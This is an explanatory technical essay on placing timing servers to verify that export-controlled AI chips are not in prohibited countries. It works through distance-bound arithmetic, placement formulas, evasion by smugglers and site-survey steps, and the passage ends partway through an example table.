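# Placing Timing Servers to Tell Which Side of a Border an AI Chip Is On

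## How a timing server limits where a chip can be

Location verification means checking where an AI chip is after it has been sold. AI chips are specialised processors that companies use to train and run large AI models, and since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China and some other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers those controls, can approve or refuse a sale but has few ways to track the chips afterwards. One way is to have a server at a known location send the chip a message over the internet and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

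### Why exporters and BIS want to know

A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the company that uses it, and each sale is a chance to divert it. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The true figure could be quite different, since investigators can count only the schemes they have found. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace likely routes, including purchases by universities and transshipment through Southeast Asia.

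To find diverted chips, BIS relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and inspections abroad. Inspections are open to fraud because a dummy server can look real, though it cannot answer a cryptographic message. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 indictment in which US prosecutors accuse three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of setting out dummy servers with serial-number stickers for inspectors after the real machines had gone to China.

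Exporters have their own reasons to care where their chips are. BIS guidance obliges sellers to make inquiries when they notice warning signs, and sellers who can show where their chips are have a better case against restrictions on a whole country. Location checks would mostly give BIS a list of chips worth inspecting in person.

Satellite positioning is poorly suited to locating chips because the signals often fail to get through data-centre walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). It is also easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites researchers who fooled GPS receivers for about $200.

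### One check, step by step

The servers that do the timing are landmark servers, which are trusted machines at known places. A single check runs like this:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a challenge, a random number that nobody could have predicted, and starts its clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored in its hardware and sends the result back.
3. The server stops its clock when the reply arrives. The elapsed time is the round-trip time (RTT), in milliseconds.
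4. The server verifies that the signature belongs to the chip it meant to test.
5. After repeating the exchange, the server keeps the shortest RTT and converts it into a distance bound, the farthest the chip can be from the server.
6. On a map, the distance bound is the radius of a circle around the server. The chip is somewhere inside.

The signature is a form of attestation, a cryptographic proof of the chip's identity. Without it, the server wouldn't know which machine it was timing. The challenge has to be unpredictable because an owner who knew it in advance could have the chip sign it early and store the answer on a computer next to the server. A relay beside the server doesn't help the owner, since the challenge must still travel to the chip to be signed. But Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access could potentially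 extract the signing key. A second device with a copy of the key could then answer from a permitted country while the chip worked elsewhere.

An unsigned proposal that builds on the IAPS report and shares its title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, uses an ordinary processor in the same machine to pass the messages along, because most AI chips cannot run the exchange alone. The designers must make sure that this processor can relay signatures but not produce them. The proposal suggests about 20 timings per server. Keeping the shortest is sound because congestion can only lengthen an RTT, so the fastest reply includes the least delay unrelated to distance.

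Converting time into distance takes one division. Light in glass fibre covers about 200,000 km per second, which is 200 km per millisecond. In an RTT of one millisecond, then, a signal can cover 200 km in all, and since it has to go out and come back, the chip can be at most 100 km away. In general:

distance bound = ½ × signal speed × RTT

Light in a vacuum travels at about 300,000 km per second, and the same sum gives 150 km per millisecond of RTT. An RTT of 3 ms therefore means at most 300 km through fibre, or 450 km by any means physics allows. (IAPS works with one-way times, so its rate for fibre is 200 km per millisecond. Anyone who applies that rate to an RTT draws a circle with twice the proper radius.)

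The choice between the two speeds can change the conclusion. IAPS used published internet delays to consider a hypothetical chip in Tokyo answering a landmark server in Osaka. The RTT was 9.33 ms, which gives a distance bound of 933 km at the fibre speed, although Tokyo is only about 400 km from Osaka. IAPS concluded that the chip could not plausibly be in China. This is correct by a narrow margin, because the nearest part of China, the corner of Jilin province that meets Russia and North Korea, is roughly 960 km from Osaka. The circle does include part of North Korea, but IAPS set that aside because the country's internet links are too poor for so quick a reply. At the vacuum speed, the same RTT gives a bound of 1,400 km, which includes Shanghai, about 1,360 km from Osaka.

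Nobody can beat the vacuum figure, but it gives a larger circle, so more chips with honest owners fail. After a moderate amount of experimenting with real delays, IAPS guessed that this might happen in more than half of cases. The fibre figure assumes the owner has no radio or laser link through the air, which could carry a reply faster than glass does. A leased private fibre line, which IAPS also treats as a threat, is less of a problem here. It removes detours and queues, but light moves no faster in it, so it cannot push an RTT below the 100 km rate. It does threaten schemes that draw tighter circles by assuming ordinary internet traffic.

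### Why a slow reply proves nothing

A short round-trip time (RTT) is strong evidence that a chip is near the timing server, because no signal can travel faster than light. A long RTT is weak evidence that the chip is far away, because the owner can delay the reply by a few milliseconds or send it by a roundabout route. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, call RTT "one-sided evidence" because the owner can inflate it but cannot reduce it below what the distance requires.

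Networks inflate the RTT even when nobody deliberately adds delay. Fibre routes are longer than the straight line (the ratio of the two is the path stretch), and switches and the chip itself add a fixed delay regardless of distance. IAPS found an average RTT of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai and about 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. Neither RTT narrows down a chip's location, because no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so at the fibre rate any RTT above 200 ms gives a circle that covers the whole planet.

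A large distance bound means only that the timing has failed to rule out China, not that the chip is there. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that regulators assume the worst in such cases. Under that rule, a smuggler gains nothing by slowing replies, because added delay makes the chip harder to clear. Honest owners with poor connections, however, have to show by other means that their chips are where they should be. AI Frontiers describes a suspiciously wide region as a red flag for tampering, but the Seoul figures suggest that bad routing would also produce wide regions fairly often.

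A missing reply is no more informative about a chip's location than a delayed one. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method works only once a chip is installed and on a network, so a chip in a crate or warehouse produces no RTT.

### Overlapping circles

Several landmark servers can time the same chip, and the chip has to be inside every one of their circles. For example, on a flat map, server B is 400 km due east of server A, and server C is 300 km north of the point midway between them. If the RTTs are 2.5 ms to A and B and 2 ms to C, the circles around A and B each have a radius of 250 km, and the circle around C has a radius of 200 km. The circles around A and B overlap in an upright lens 100 km wide and 300 km tall. The circle around C covers only the top of that lens, so the chip must be in a patch about 50 km from top to bottom and a little under 60 km across.

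If the owner adds one millisecond to every reply, all three radii grow by 100 km and the region expands to nearly 300 km in each direction, but it still contains the chip's true position. Added delay can enlarge the region but can never exclude the chip from it, provided that the server converts time to distance at a speed the owner's signals cannot exceed.

Alpay and Alpay tried this on rented machines, using the public probes of RIPE Atlas, an internet measurement network, as landmark servers. For a machine with an Nvidia B200 chip, the nearest probe recorded 0.79 ms, which gives a circle with a radius of 79 km. The overlap of all the circles placed the machine within 44 km of the data centre its provider named and excluded all 11 decoy sites. The result was much less precise for a GPU in Sofia, where the servers were fewer and more distant. Its smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km,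 and the overlap could not exclude Reykjavik. The probes timed the B200's host machine on the network, not a signature from the chip, so the experiment tested the geometry and left identifying the chip to a separate hardware fingerprint.

### Excluding a country and confirming an address

Checking a chip's location can mean two different things, and each needs different evidence. An exclusion test checks that the chip cannot be in prohibited territory, while a site confirmation checks that it is at or near its registered address.

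An exclusion test may need only one circle. If the distance bound is smaller than the server's clearance (its distance from the nearest prohibited territory), the chip passes wherever it is in the circle. If a single circle crosses a border, the overlap of several may still avoid it. Site confirmation requires a region about as small as the error the regulator will tolerate. A region that merely contains the registered address is not enough, because a slow enough reply gives a region that contains every address on Earth.

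One check can be easy for a chip while the other is hard. If a chip in eastern Australia answers a server in Sydney in 20 ms, it must be within 2,000 km of the server. China is several thousand kilometres further away, so the exclusion test is easy. But Melbourne, Brisbane and Adelaide are also within that distance, so this RTT cannot show which city the chip is in. The difficulty is reversed in Gdańsk, on Poland's Baltic coast. An RTT of 1.2 ms to a server in the city puts the chip within 120 km, which is decent support for a registered address there. But Kaliningrad, which belongs to Russia, is only about 100 km away by IAPS's figure, so the same RTT cannot rule out Russia.

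Current proposals need different checks. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to verify whether a chip "has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern" (committee text, quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026), which is an exclusion test. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) would have a single body record each chip's intended location and report any chip found outside it, which is closer to site confirmation. The difference matters for enforcement because a chip that moves from one permitted country to another, perhaps as the first leg of a longer journey, still passes every exclusion test.

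Whichever check a regulator chooses, someone has to decide where the landmark servers go, how many to install and who runs them. A server's location determines how short the RTT must be to clear a chip. If the server is 50 km from prohibited territory, an RTT above half a millisecond can't clear the chip on its own, even at the fibre rate. The number of servers determines how many data centres have one close enough to meet that limit. Who runs them matters because the server measures the RTT with its own clock, and the circle is drawn around the server's stated position. Anyone able to falsify either could clear a chip in Shanghai. Errors can also be honest mistakes. Of the 169 probes that answered in Alpay and Alpay's B200 test, one reported an RTT of under a millisecond from a registered position so distant that the reply would have had to travel faster than light.

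## Working out how close a server must be

A chip passes the exclusion test when its distance bound is smaller than the landmark server's clearance. The bound comes from a measured RTT, which a planner who is still choosing a site doesn't have. So the planner has to predict the RTT for a chip at a given distance from the server, then work out how far away the chip can be and still pass.

### The placement rule

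The calculation uses four quantities:

- x is the straight-line distance from the chip to the server, in km.
- f is the path stretch. It equals 2 if the fibre route is twice as long as the straight line.
- t is the fixed delay, in ms.
- b is the server's clearance, in km.

The challenge travels fx km to the chip and the reply travels fx km back. Light covers 200 km of fibre in a millisecond, so the whole trip of 2fx km takes fx/100 ms. Adding the fixed delay gives:

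RTT = fx/100 + t

The server converts this RTT into distance at 100 km per millisecond. The conversion treats all of the time as straight-line travel, detours and fixed delay included, so the distance bound comes out at fx + 100t. The chip passes if that is less than b. Solving for x gives the coverage radius:

coverage radius = (b − 100t) / f

A regulator who prefers the vacuum speed changes the conversion but not the RTT, because an honest owner's signals still go through glass. Each millisecond now counts for 150 km, the distance bound becomes 1.5fx + 150t, and the radius shrinks:

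coverage radius = (b − 150t) / (1.5f)

With a path stretch of 2 and a fixed delay of 0.2 ms, the two formulas give these results:

| Clearance | RTT must be under (fibre) | Coverage radius (fibre) | RTT must be under (vacuum) | Coverage radius (vacuum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,900 km | 19 ms | 940 km | 12.7 ms | 623 km |
| 100 km | 1 ms | 40 km | 0.67 ms | 23 km |
| 30 km | 0.3 ms | 5 km | 0.2 ms | 0 km |

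Path stretch matters most far from a border, and fixed delay matters most close to one. With 1,900 km of clearance, raising the fixed delay from 0.2 ms to 1 ms shortens the fibre-speed radius only from 940 to 900 km, while raising the path stretch from 2 to 3 shortens it to 627 km. With 100 km of clearance, a path stretch of 3 still leaves a radius of 27 km, but a fixed delay of 1 ms reduces the radius to zero because that delay alone accounts for the full 100 km.

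The values of 2 and 0.2 ms are round numbers for illustration, and real routes vary a lot. IAPS describes a packet that travelled 11,050 km from Moscow to its website in New York, by way of Stockholm and Munich. The straight-line distance is about 7,500 km, so the path stretch was about 1.5. Ordinary internet delays suggest higher values, partly because routers and queues add time. If all the delay counts as distance, IAPS's figures imply a stretch of about 2.3 between Tokyo and Osaka, 3.6 between Shanghai and Osaka, and around 40 between Seoul and Shanghai. A planner would have to calibrate the local values by timing replies between known places.

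Alpay and Alpay recorded an RTT of 0.79 ms for a machine with a B200 chip, which is the RTT the formula predicts for a server about 30 km away. With that RTT, the machine would pass at any server with more than 79 km of clearance, or 119 km at the vacuum speed. For a machine with an older Nvidia chip, the V100, the smallest circle had a radius of 298 km, so it couldn't have passed at a server with 100 km of clearance.

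### Why the server belongs beside the chips

A server on the border has no clearance, so it can never confirm that a chip is on its side. A server far behind the chips has plenty of clearance, but the longer route to the chips uses up more than the extra clearance gained.

To see why, take a data centre B km from a straight border. If the planner moves the server x km from the data centre, directly away from the border, its clearance rises to B + x. The distance bound is fx + 100t, as before. The chip then passes with this much to spare:

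margin = B − 100t − (f − 1)x

A fibre route is never shorter than the straight line and in practice is always longer, so f is greater than 1 and the margin falls with every kilometre. If the server moves towards the border instead, its clearance drops to B − x, and the margin falls faster:

margin = B − 100t − (f + 1)x

In both cases the margin is greatest when x is zero. Moving the server in any other direction gives a result between these two, because moving it x km can't change its clearance by more than x km.

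Suppose the data centre is 100 km from the border, with the same path stretch and fixed delay as in the table. If the server is next to the chips, they pass with 80 km to spare at the fibre speed. Moving the server 20 km towards the border cuts the margin to 20 km, and at 27 km the chips fail. Moving it 20 km away from the border instead leaves a margin of 60 km, and the chips pass until the server is 80 km behind them. So if a server has to cover several data centres and can't be next to all of them, it is better to place it on the side away from the border.

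Even with the server right next to the chip (x = 0), the margin is B − 100t, so a chip within 100t km of the border fails wherever the planner puts the server. For a fixed delay of 0.2 ms, that strip is 20 km wide at the fibre speed and 30 km wide at the vacuum speed. Adding servers doesn't help, because the circle around each one has a radius of at least x + 100t and so contains every point within 100t km of the chip. The overlap of the circles therefore contains those points too. The only way to narrow the strip is to shorten the fixed delay.

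*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes security hardware that could enforce rules on AI chips, also says that precision would depend on how close the server is. The check would typically locate a chip only to a country, but a server very close to the chip could locate it far more precisely. The proposal suggests that an owner who doesn't want to reveal that much could have the chip delay its replies until the measurement only just confirms that it is in the permitted region. In the example above, the 80 km of margin would allow up to 0.8 ms of deliberate delay.

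Bill Foster, a physicist and US congressman who helped introduce the Chip Security Act, would put the server inside the data centre. His *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (2025) describes a trusted module that sends a challenge to each chip in turn. If the signed reply arrives within 10 microseconds, the chip is less than a mile away, since light in a vacuum can only travel 1.5 km and back in that time. The 10-microsecond limit is a design target, and meeting it depends on the chip signing almost instantly. An on-site module has its own trust problem, because the owner controls the building.

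### What each speed protects against

If the test assumes that signals travel at the fibre speed, even a perfectly direct leased private line can't get a chip in prohibited territory through it. Smugglers could easily afford such a line. IAPS estimates that dark fibre, which is spare cable that customers run with their own equipment, rents for roughly $100 to $1,500 per mile per month. A line from Kaliningrad to Gdańsk would therefore cost about $7,800 to $117,000 a month.

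Honest owners could lease better lines too. With 100 km of clearance, cutting the path stretch from 2 to 1.3 extends the coverage radius from 40 to 62 km. If only a few data centres lie just outside the 40 km radius, leasing better lines for them might be cheaper than adding another server.

Using the vacuum speed protects against signals that travel through air. A reply from d km away takes d/150 ms over a straight radio or laser link, and the fibre conversion turns that time into only two-thirds of d. With the fixed delay included, a chip with such a link passes the fibre-speed test if d is less than 1.5(b − 100t). For a fixed delay of 0.2 ms and 100 km of clearance, the limit is 120 km, so a chip 20 km inside prohibited territory could pass. With 1,900 km of clearance, the limit is 2,820 km, but the smuggler would need a straight link nearly that long. With 30 km, the limit is 15 km, which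 doesn't reach the border.

Those limits assume that the smuggler can't shorten the fixed delay. Some of it comes from switches, which a private link can avoid. With no fixed delay, the limits rise to 150, 2,850 and 45 km, so even a server with 30 km of clearance could wrongly pass a chip 15 km over the border. Links of 45 or 150 km need only a few radio towers. An underground link would also work if it used hollow-core fibre, a newer kind of cable that carries light through air instead of glass.

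IAPS doubts that a smuggler would gain much from radio or lasers, because switching a signal from fibre to another medium and back adds delay. It suggests looking for unusual links by tracing routes, reading internet providers' logs and working with the exchanges where networks meet. It would use the speed of light in a vacuum for the calculation only if the threat proves serious. That seems reasonable for a server 1,900 km from prohibited territory, where cheating takes a very long link, but less so for one 100 km away.

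Using the vacuum speed also removes the largest share of the covered area near a border. In the table's examples, the vacuum-speed area is 44% of the fibre-speed area for a clearance of 1,900 km, 34% for 100 km and zero for 30 km. If honest chips were spread evenly across the fibre-speed area, 56%, 66% and 100% of them would fail at the vacuum speed. This roughly agrees with IAPS's guess that more than half might fail, but partly by luck, because that guess came from real delays. Real chips cluster in cities, so one well-placed server could let a large share of them pass.

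A regulator might also want a safety margin, for example to allow for errors in the server's recorded position. At the fibre speed, requiring chips to pass by a margin of m km reduces the coverage radius by m/f km. With 100 km of clearance, a 10 km margin reduces the radius from 40 to 35 km.

### How long a chip takes to answer

The 0.2 ms in these examples leaves the chip little time to sign anything. Whether 0.2 ms is realistic depends on what the chip has to do before it replies.

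*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's confidential computing system, describes the steps in a chip's attestation. Each GPU derives a signing key from measurements of its firmware and a secret fused into its hardware. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip, then requests a report, which the GPU signs. Finally, the verifier compares the measurements in the report with a list of approved values. Little of this needs repeating every time a landmark server times the chip, but published timings tend to cover the whole procedure.

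*EnclaveX* (2026) timed attestation for an H200, a close relative of the H100, together with a virtual machine protected by Intel's security hardware. The verifier ran on the same host, so there was no network delay. Over 100 runs, attestation took 1.161 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.031 seconds. At the fibre rate, the average corresponds to about 116,000 km, nearly three times the distance around the Earth, and the standard deviation to 3,100 km. The paper also timed an alternative in which software on the host signs the evidence. That averaged 14.7 ms, or 1,470 km.

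The cloud company io.net gives even longer times. In its *confidential compute attestation guide*, it tells customers to expect a GPU check to take 45 to 60 seconds the first time, including downloading reference files, and 30 to 45 seconds afterwards. Speed has not been a priority because, as Nvidia puts it, attestation is typically a one-time event at start-up. The hardware fingerprint that Tee and Happel propose as a replacement for the signing key takes about 2.9 seconds on an H200.

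The placement rule requires the time a GPU takes to sign a random number, but none of these figures gives that time on its own. A fast ordinary processor can produce a common type of digital signature in well under a millisecond, but small security processors are often much slower.

The prototype that developers have already demonstrated on H100 chips could provide a better figure, but neither of the two sources cited here gives its response time. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary and say Nvidia is building its own version, which will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that the demonstration used Google's cloud service to supply the landmark servers.

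CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in support of the bill, also mentions working H100 prototypes but gives no timings for them. It says the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km), which allows an RTT of 0.8 ms at the fibre speed. With a path stretch of 2 and a fixed delay of 0.2 ms, the server would have to be within 30 km of the chip. If signing took a millisecond inside the timed exchange, the distance bound would be over 100 km even for a server in the same room. So 50-mile accuracy may be achievable, but only with nearby servers and a very quick reply.

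### Keeping the signature out of the timed exchange

If the chip signs while the clock is running, the signing time is part of the fixed delay. For a server with 1,900 km of clearance, adding a 5 ms signature to the other 0.2 ms of delay reduces the fibre-speed radius from 940 to 690 km. That server can't clear any chip once the signature takes 18.8 ms. The limit is 0.8 ms for a server with 100 km of clearance and 0.1 ms for one with 30 km.

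One remedy is to subtract the expected signing time from the RTT. This is safe only if nobody can make the chip sign faster than expected. If the server subtracts 5 ms but the owner gets the chip to sign in 4 ms, the distance bound is 100 km too short. Tee and Happel warn that owners could speed up a slow computation by optimising it or overclocking the chip. For their own fingerprint, a speed-up of just 1% would save 29 ms, enough to make the bound 2,900 km too short.

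Comparing the signed reply with an ordinary ping to the same machine doesn't remove the problem. The difference between the two still includes the signing time, so somebody has to decide how short the signing time could be.

A safer approach is to time something much simpler than a signature. Cryptographers have worked on such exchanges since the 1990s, under the name distance-bounding protocols. An exchange suited to AI chips could run like this:

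1. Before the clock starts, the chip generates a random number and keeps it secret inside its security hardware.
2. The server sends its own random number and starts the clock.
3. The chip combines the two numbers bit by bit, which takes almost no time, and sends back the result.
4. The server stops the clock.
5. The chip signs a record of both numbers, taking as long as it needs. The server checks the signature and confirms that the numbers match the reply it timed.

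A computer beside the server can't answer on the chip's behalf, because it doesn't have the secret number when the challenge arrives. If it guesses, the reply won't match the record the chip signs later. For this to work, the chip must never release the secret early, and its security hardware must produce the quick reply itself. Passing messages through the host computer still adds delay, but 10 microseconds adds only 1 km to the distance bound at the speed of signals in fibre.

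IAPS thinks the security modules already in Nvidia and AMD chips could probably handle a challenge and response after a firmware update. Manufacturers would have to build the quick reply as an extra feature, since the attestation in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* ends in a signed report. The quick reply may not be worth building for servers far from any border, but servers within about 100 km of one probably need it, unless the chip turns out to sign very quickly.

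### The Japan and China case, reworked

In IAPS's example of a chip in Tokyo and a server in Osaka, an average one-way time of 4.665 ms gave a distance bound of 933 km.

The nearest point in China, the corner of Jilin province, is at about 42.42° north and 130.64° east. That is about 957 km from central Osaka, at 34.69° north and 135.50° east, so the timing fails to rule out China by 24 km, or 0.24 ms of RTT.

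The chip fails the test for Russia, which IAPS also counts as a restricted country, because Cape Povorotny, on the Russian coast near the port of Nakhodka, is about 910 km from Osaka, inside the circle. IAPS doesn't mention this.

At the vacuum speed, the bound is 1,400 km, and the chip isn't close to passing the test for either country. Passing for China would require an RTT below 6.4 ms, but the RTT was 9.33 ms.

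The placement rule gives the same answers. If 0.2 ms of the RTT is fixed delay and Tokyo is 400 km from Osaka, the path stretch is about 2.28. With 957 km of clearance from China, the Osaka server has a coverage radius of about 411 km at the fibre speed, which only just includes Tokyo. With 910 km of clearance from Russia, the radius is 390 km, just short of Tokyo. At the vacuum speed, the radius for China is 271 km, which includes Nagoya but not Tokyo.

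All of this assumes that the chip answers as quickly as the servers in the published measurements, which exchanged ordinary pings. If producing a signature added more than 0.24 ms, the Tokyo chip would fail for China too. However, IAPS used an average time, and a server that used the shortest of several reply times would do somewhat better.

In IAPS's second example, the Japanese buyer has resold the chip to a company in Shanghai. The one-way time to Osaka is now 24.24 ms, so the distance bound is 4,848 km and the chip correctly fails. It would fail even with a perfectly straight fibre line, because the distance bound can't be less than 1,360 km, the true distance to Osaka.

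In principle, the smuggler could beat the test with a straight link through the air. The signal would travel from Shanghai and back in 9.07 ms, and 0.2 ms of fixed delay would bring the RTT to 9.27 ms. That is slightly less than the RTT from Tokyo, and the chip would pass the test for China if the test assumed fibre speed. In practice, the smuggler would need a chain of ships or aircraft to relay the signal across the East China Sea. A satellite would be too slow, because even one 350 km up, lower than most satellites fly, would lengthen the path to more than 1,500 km and push the RTT above 10 ms.

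To decide where servers can work, IAPS calls a location "in-coverage" if the shortest distance from it to restricted territory is greater than D, the distance bound. If the location is the server's, this is the exclusion test. The condition is correct, but D comes from a measured reply, so a planner can't apply it to a site with no server without first predicting D. The placement rule replaces D with the prediction fx + 100t.

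The wording could also refer to the chip's location, but that reading is unsafe because the circle is centred on the server. Tokyo is about 1,090 km from China, so a distance bound of 933 km would seem to leave more than 150 km to spare, but the true margin, measured from the server, is 24 km. The mistake can also reverse a result. Suppose a chip is 100 km from the border and its server is 30 km closer to the border. With the usual path stretch of 2 and fixed delay of 0.2 ms, the distance bound is 80 km. The server is only 70 km from the border, so the circle crosses it and the chip should fail, but the chip would pass if the bound were compared with its own distance of 100 km.

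IAPS assumed for the sake of the exercise that Tokyo had no landmark server. A server 10 km from the chip, with a path stretch of 2 and a fixed delay of 0.2 ms, would give a distance bound of 40 km, or 60 km at the speed of light in a vacuum. Since Tokyo is more than 900 km from China, Russia and North Korea, the chip would pass easily for all three countries at either speed, even if the signature took several milliseconds.

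## Choosing sites and calibrating them

Under the placement rule, a landmark server should be beside the chips on the network, which a map of buildings doesn't show. Two machines on the same street exchange messages over whatever route their carriers have arranged, and that route may run through another city or country.

### Why the nearest building may be far away

*Examining Lower Latency Routing with Overlay Networks* (Kedia and Ganesh, 2023) showed that local traffic to the University of California campus in San Diego goes up to Los Angeles and back. The networks involved have no common meeting point in San Diego. Los Angeles is about 180 km away, so a message that takes this route between two machines in San Diego travels at least 360 km each way. The RTT is therefore at least 3.6 ms, and the distance bound at least 360 km, even if the machines are in neighbouring buildings.

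Some domestic traffic leaves the country. Ćosić and El Cham (2026), in *The IXP landscape in the SEE region*, counted such routes in south-eastern Europe. In Albania, 19 of 72 domestic routes (26%) went abroad, compared with 15 of 2,031 in Bulgaria and none of 25 in North Macedonia. One route between two Albanian networks passed through Frankfurt, Zurich and Milan and took more than 90 ms. At the fibre rate, that gives a distance bound of over 9,000 km, enough to reach Beijing.

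This usually happens because the carriers don't connect to each other locally. They could connect at an internet exchange, a facility where networks hand traffic directly to one another, but *Five Blind Men and the Internet* (2025) found that 50 countries have no exchange and about half have only one. An exchange also helps little if the biggest carrier doesn't join. Ćosić and El Cham note that former monopolies often strongly influence local exchanges, that some carriers don't trade traffic openly there, and that larger ones may prefer foreign hubs.

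Mistakes cause detours too. In *Why Indian internet traffic routes from outside of India?* (Bhatia, 2021), a network engineer explains that a carrier may forget to announce some of its addresses to domestic networks, or may announce a narrower block of addresses abroad than at home. Routers always follow the narrower announcement, so domestic traffic to those addresses goes abroad.

Even without mistakes, messages can take slow routes, because the protocol that chooses routes between networks ignores delay. A network first applies its commercial preferences, such as favouring routes through its own customers, and then prefers routes that cross fewer networks. *Latency-Aware Inter-domain Routing* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a test machine in Washington, DC, whose messages went to Singapore because its carrier preferred a customer's route. The company it was contacting used the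 same address for its sites in both cities. The RTT was over 250 ms, although the Washington site could have answered in 2 ms. Each landmark server should therefore have its own address, so that a chip's reply can't go to the wrong server.

Cloud providers' private networks between data centres add another complication. *Cost-effective and performant virtual WANs with CORNIFER*, a 2024 paper on cloud networks, splits the delay into the time over the public internet to the provider's entry point and the time over the provider's own network to the data centre. The entry point can be in the wrong direction. In one of Lin and colleagues' cases, traffic from Perth to a Google machine in Mumbai entered Google's network in Sydney, on the far side of Australia, and took 196 ms, while the public route through Singapore took 149 ms. The extra 47 ms would add 4,700 km to a distance bound.

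Private networks are sometimes faster than the public internet and sometimes slower, so a planner has to measure each case. *Saving Private WAN* (2024) compared private and public routes for 21 of Microsoft's Azure data centres. The public internet was strictly faster in about 34% of cases, but in about 23% it was slower by more than 25 ms. *Measuring Latency Reduction and the Digital Divide of Cloud Edge Datacenters* (2023) found that private networks make little difference to the shortest delays on continents with good public infrastructure.

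Like any added delay, these detours can't clear a smuggled chip, but they can make honest ones fail.

### Where to put the machine

A rented cloud machine is the quickest option. The unsigned proposal that builds on the IAPS report recommends renting from cloud providers, but it prefers data centres with direct connections to the chip users' carriers over those behind a private network. The planner also has to trust the provider about where the machine is. *GeoFINDR* (Ider and Laurent, 2025) describes a timing method designed to catch cloud providers that misstate a machine's location, and it recommends a purpose-built set of landmark servers for real use. If the chips are in a cloud provider's data centre, a machine rented in the same building may still have the shortest route to them.

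A carrier-neutral data centre rents space to anyone and lets tenants connect to any carrier in the building. The planner can install a physical server there, record its exact position and buy connections to the carriers that serve the chips. This costs more than renting a cloud machine, but it removes most detours if the right carriers are present. A carrier-neutral data centre is probably the best default site for a server that has to cover several owners' chips.

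Connecting the server to an internet exchange, which is often inside a carrier-neutral data centre, can give it short routes to many networks. The exchange's membership list doesn't reliably show which networks those are, because some members connect from far away over a rented link, a practice called remote peering. The Internet Society's *When “Nearby” Isn’t Nearby*, based on the paper *Too Remote to Be Local* (2025), reports that remote peering can add more than 60 ms to a single step of a route, and that some traffic travelled at least four times the direct distance.

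Putting the landmark server on the chip owner's premises gives the shortest route to the chips, and close to a border no other route may be short enough. The server could be another piece of the same security hardware, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests for its own devices. But if the owner smuggles the server along with the chips, the RTT stays short, so something else, such as an inspection, has to show that the server hasn't moved. Timing the server from outside the premises helps only a little, because the distances to the premises and the border are the same as when timing the chips directly. The only advantage is that a dedicated server can answer faster than an AI chip.

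### The site survey

A survey finds out which of these options works for a particular group of data centres:

1. List the data centres that hold controlled chips, and measure how far each is from prohibited territory.
2. Identify the carriers that connect each data centre to the internet.
3. Find out where those carriers exchange traffic, and shortlist sites there.
4. Measure the shortest RTT from each site to each data centre, at several hours and on several days.
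5. Trace the routes from both ends.
6. Reject sites whose detours make the distance bound larger than their clearance.
7. Keep a second site on a different carrier.

The list of data centres can come from export licences and sales records. The unsigned proposal would start with countries that legally import many chips. Avellar and Grunewald would put servers in or near the main data-centre hubs. The chip owners know who their carriers are, and PeeringDB, a public database, lists the exchanges where network operators report being present.

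RIPE Atlas can help narrow the shortlist before the planner rents anything. By June 2025 it had more than 13,400 small probes and 800 better-connected machines called anchors (Hestina, 2025). Suess's *Introducing Region Meshes* describes one of its newer tools, which uses monthly tests between probes in the same country to show which routes stay in that country and which pass through an exchange. By default the tool uses only exchanges to place a route on the map, because location databases often misplace routers. *Country-in-the-Middle*, a 2025 study of more than 9,000 routes to government websites, dealt with similar problems by checking routes by hand. A planner who sees an apparent detour abroad should also check the route by hand before rejecting a site.

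Routes need tracing from both ends because the reply may take a different route from the challenge. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) explains that the standard tool, traceroute, shows only the outward route. A site can therefore look well connected while its replies return through another country.

Firewalls may also block ordinary pings. Alpay and Alpay got no answer to pings from the B200 machine they located, so they timed replies from an open port instead. In a survey of data centres whose owners have agreed to take part, it is simpler for the owners to open a port for the landmark servers.

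How many hours and days to measure depends on how close the border is. *Selection of Landmarks for Efficient Active Geolocation* (Cho, Weinberg and colleagues, 2024) compared a day of RTTs between RIPE Atlas anchors around the world. It found that the shortest RTTs in any one hour were at least 99.5% correlated with those in any other, and concluded that the time of day was unimportant. That is reasonable for telling one country from another at long range, but highly correlated RTTs can still differ by enough to matter near a border. If the RTTs had a standard deviation of 80 ms, a correlation of 99.5% would still allow typical differences of about 8 ms, which would change the distance bound by about 800 km. Measuring over several days also matters, because delays on long routes typically hold steady for only hours or days.

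To see how the results might look, suppose a data centre is 100 km from a border and the planner has three candidate sites:

| Site | Distance from chips | Clearance | Shortest RTT | Distance bound (fibre) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented cloud machine | 10 km | 95 km | 4.3 ms | 430 km | −335 km |
| Carrier-neutral data centre | 25 km | 110 km | 0.7 ms | 70 km | 40 km |
| Internet exchange | 30 km | 105 km | 0.8 ms | 80 km | 25 km |

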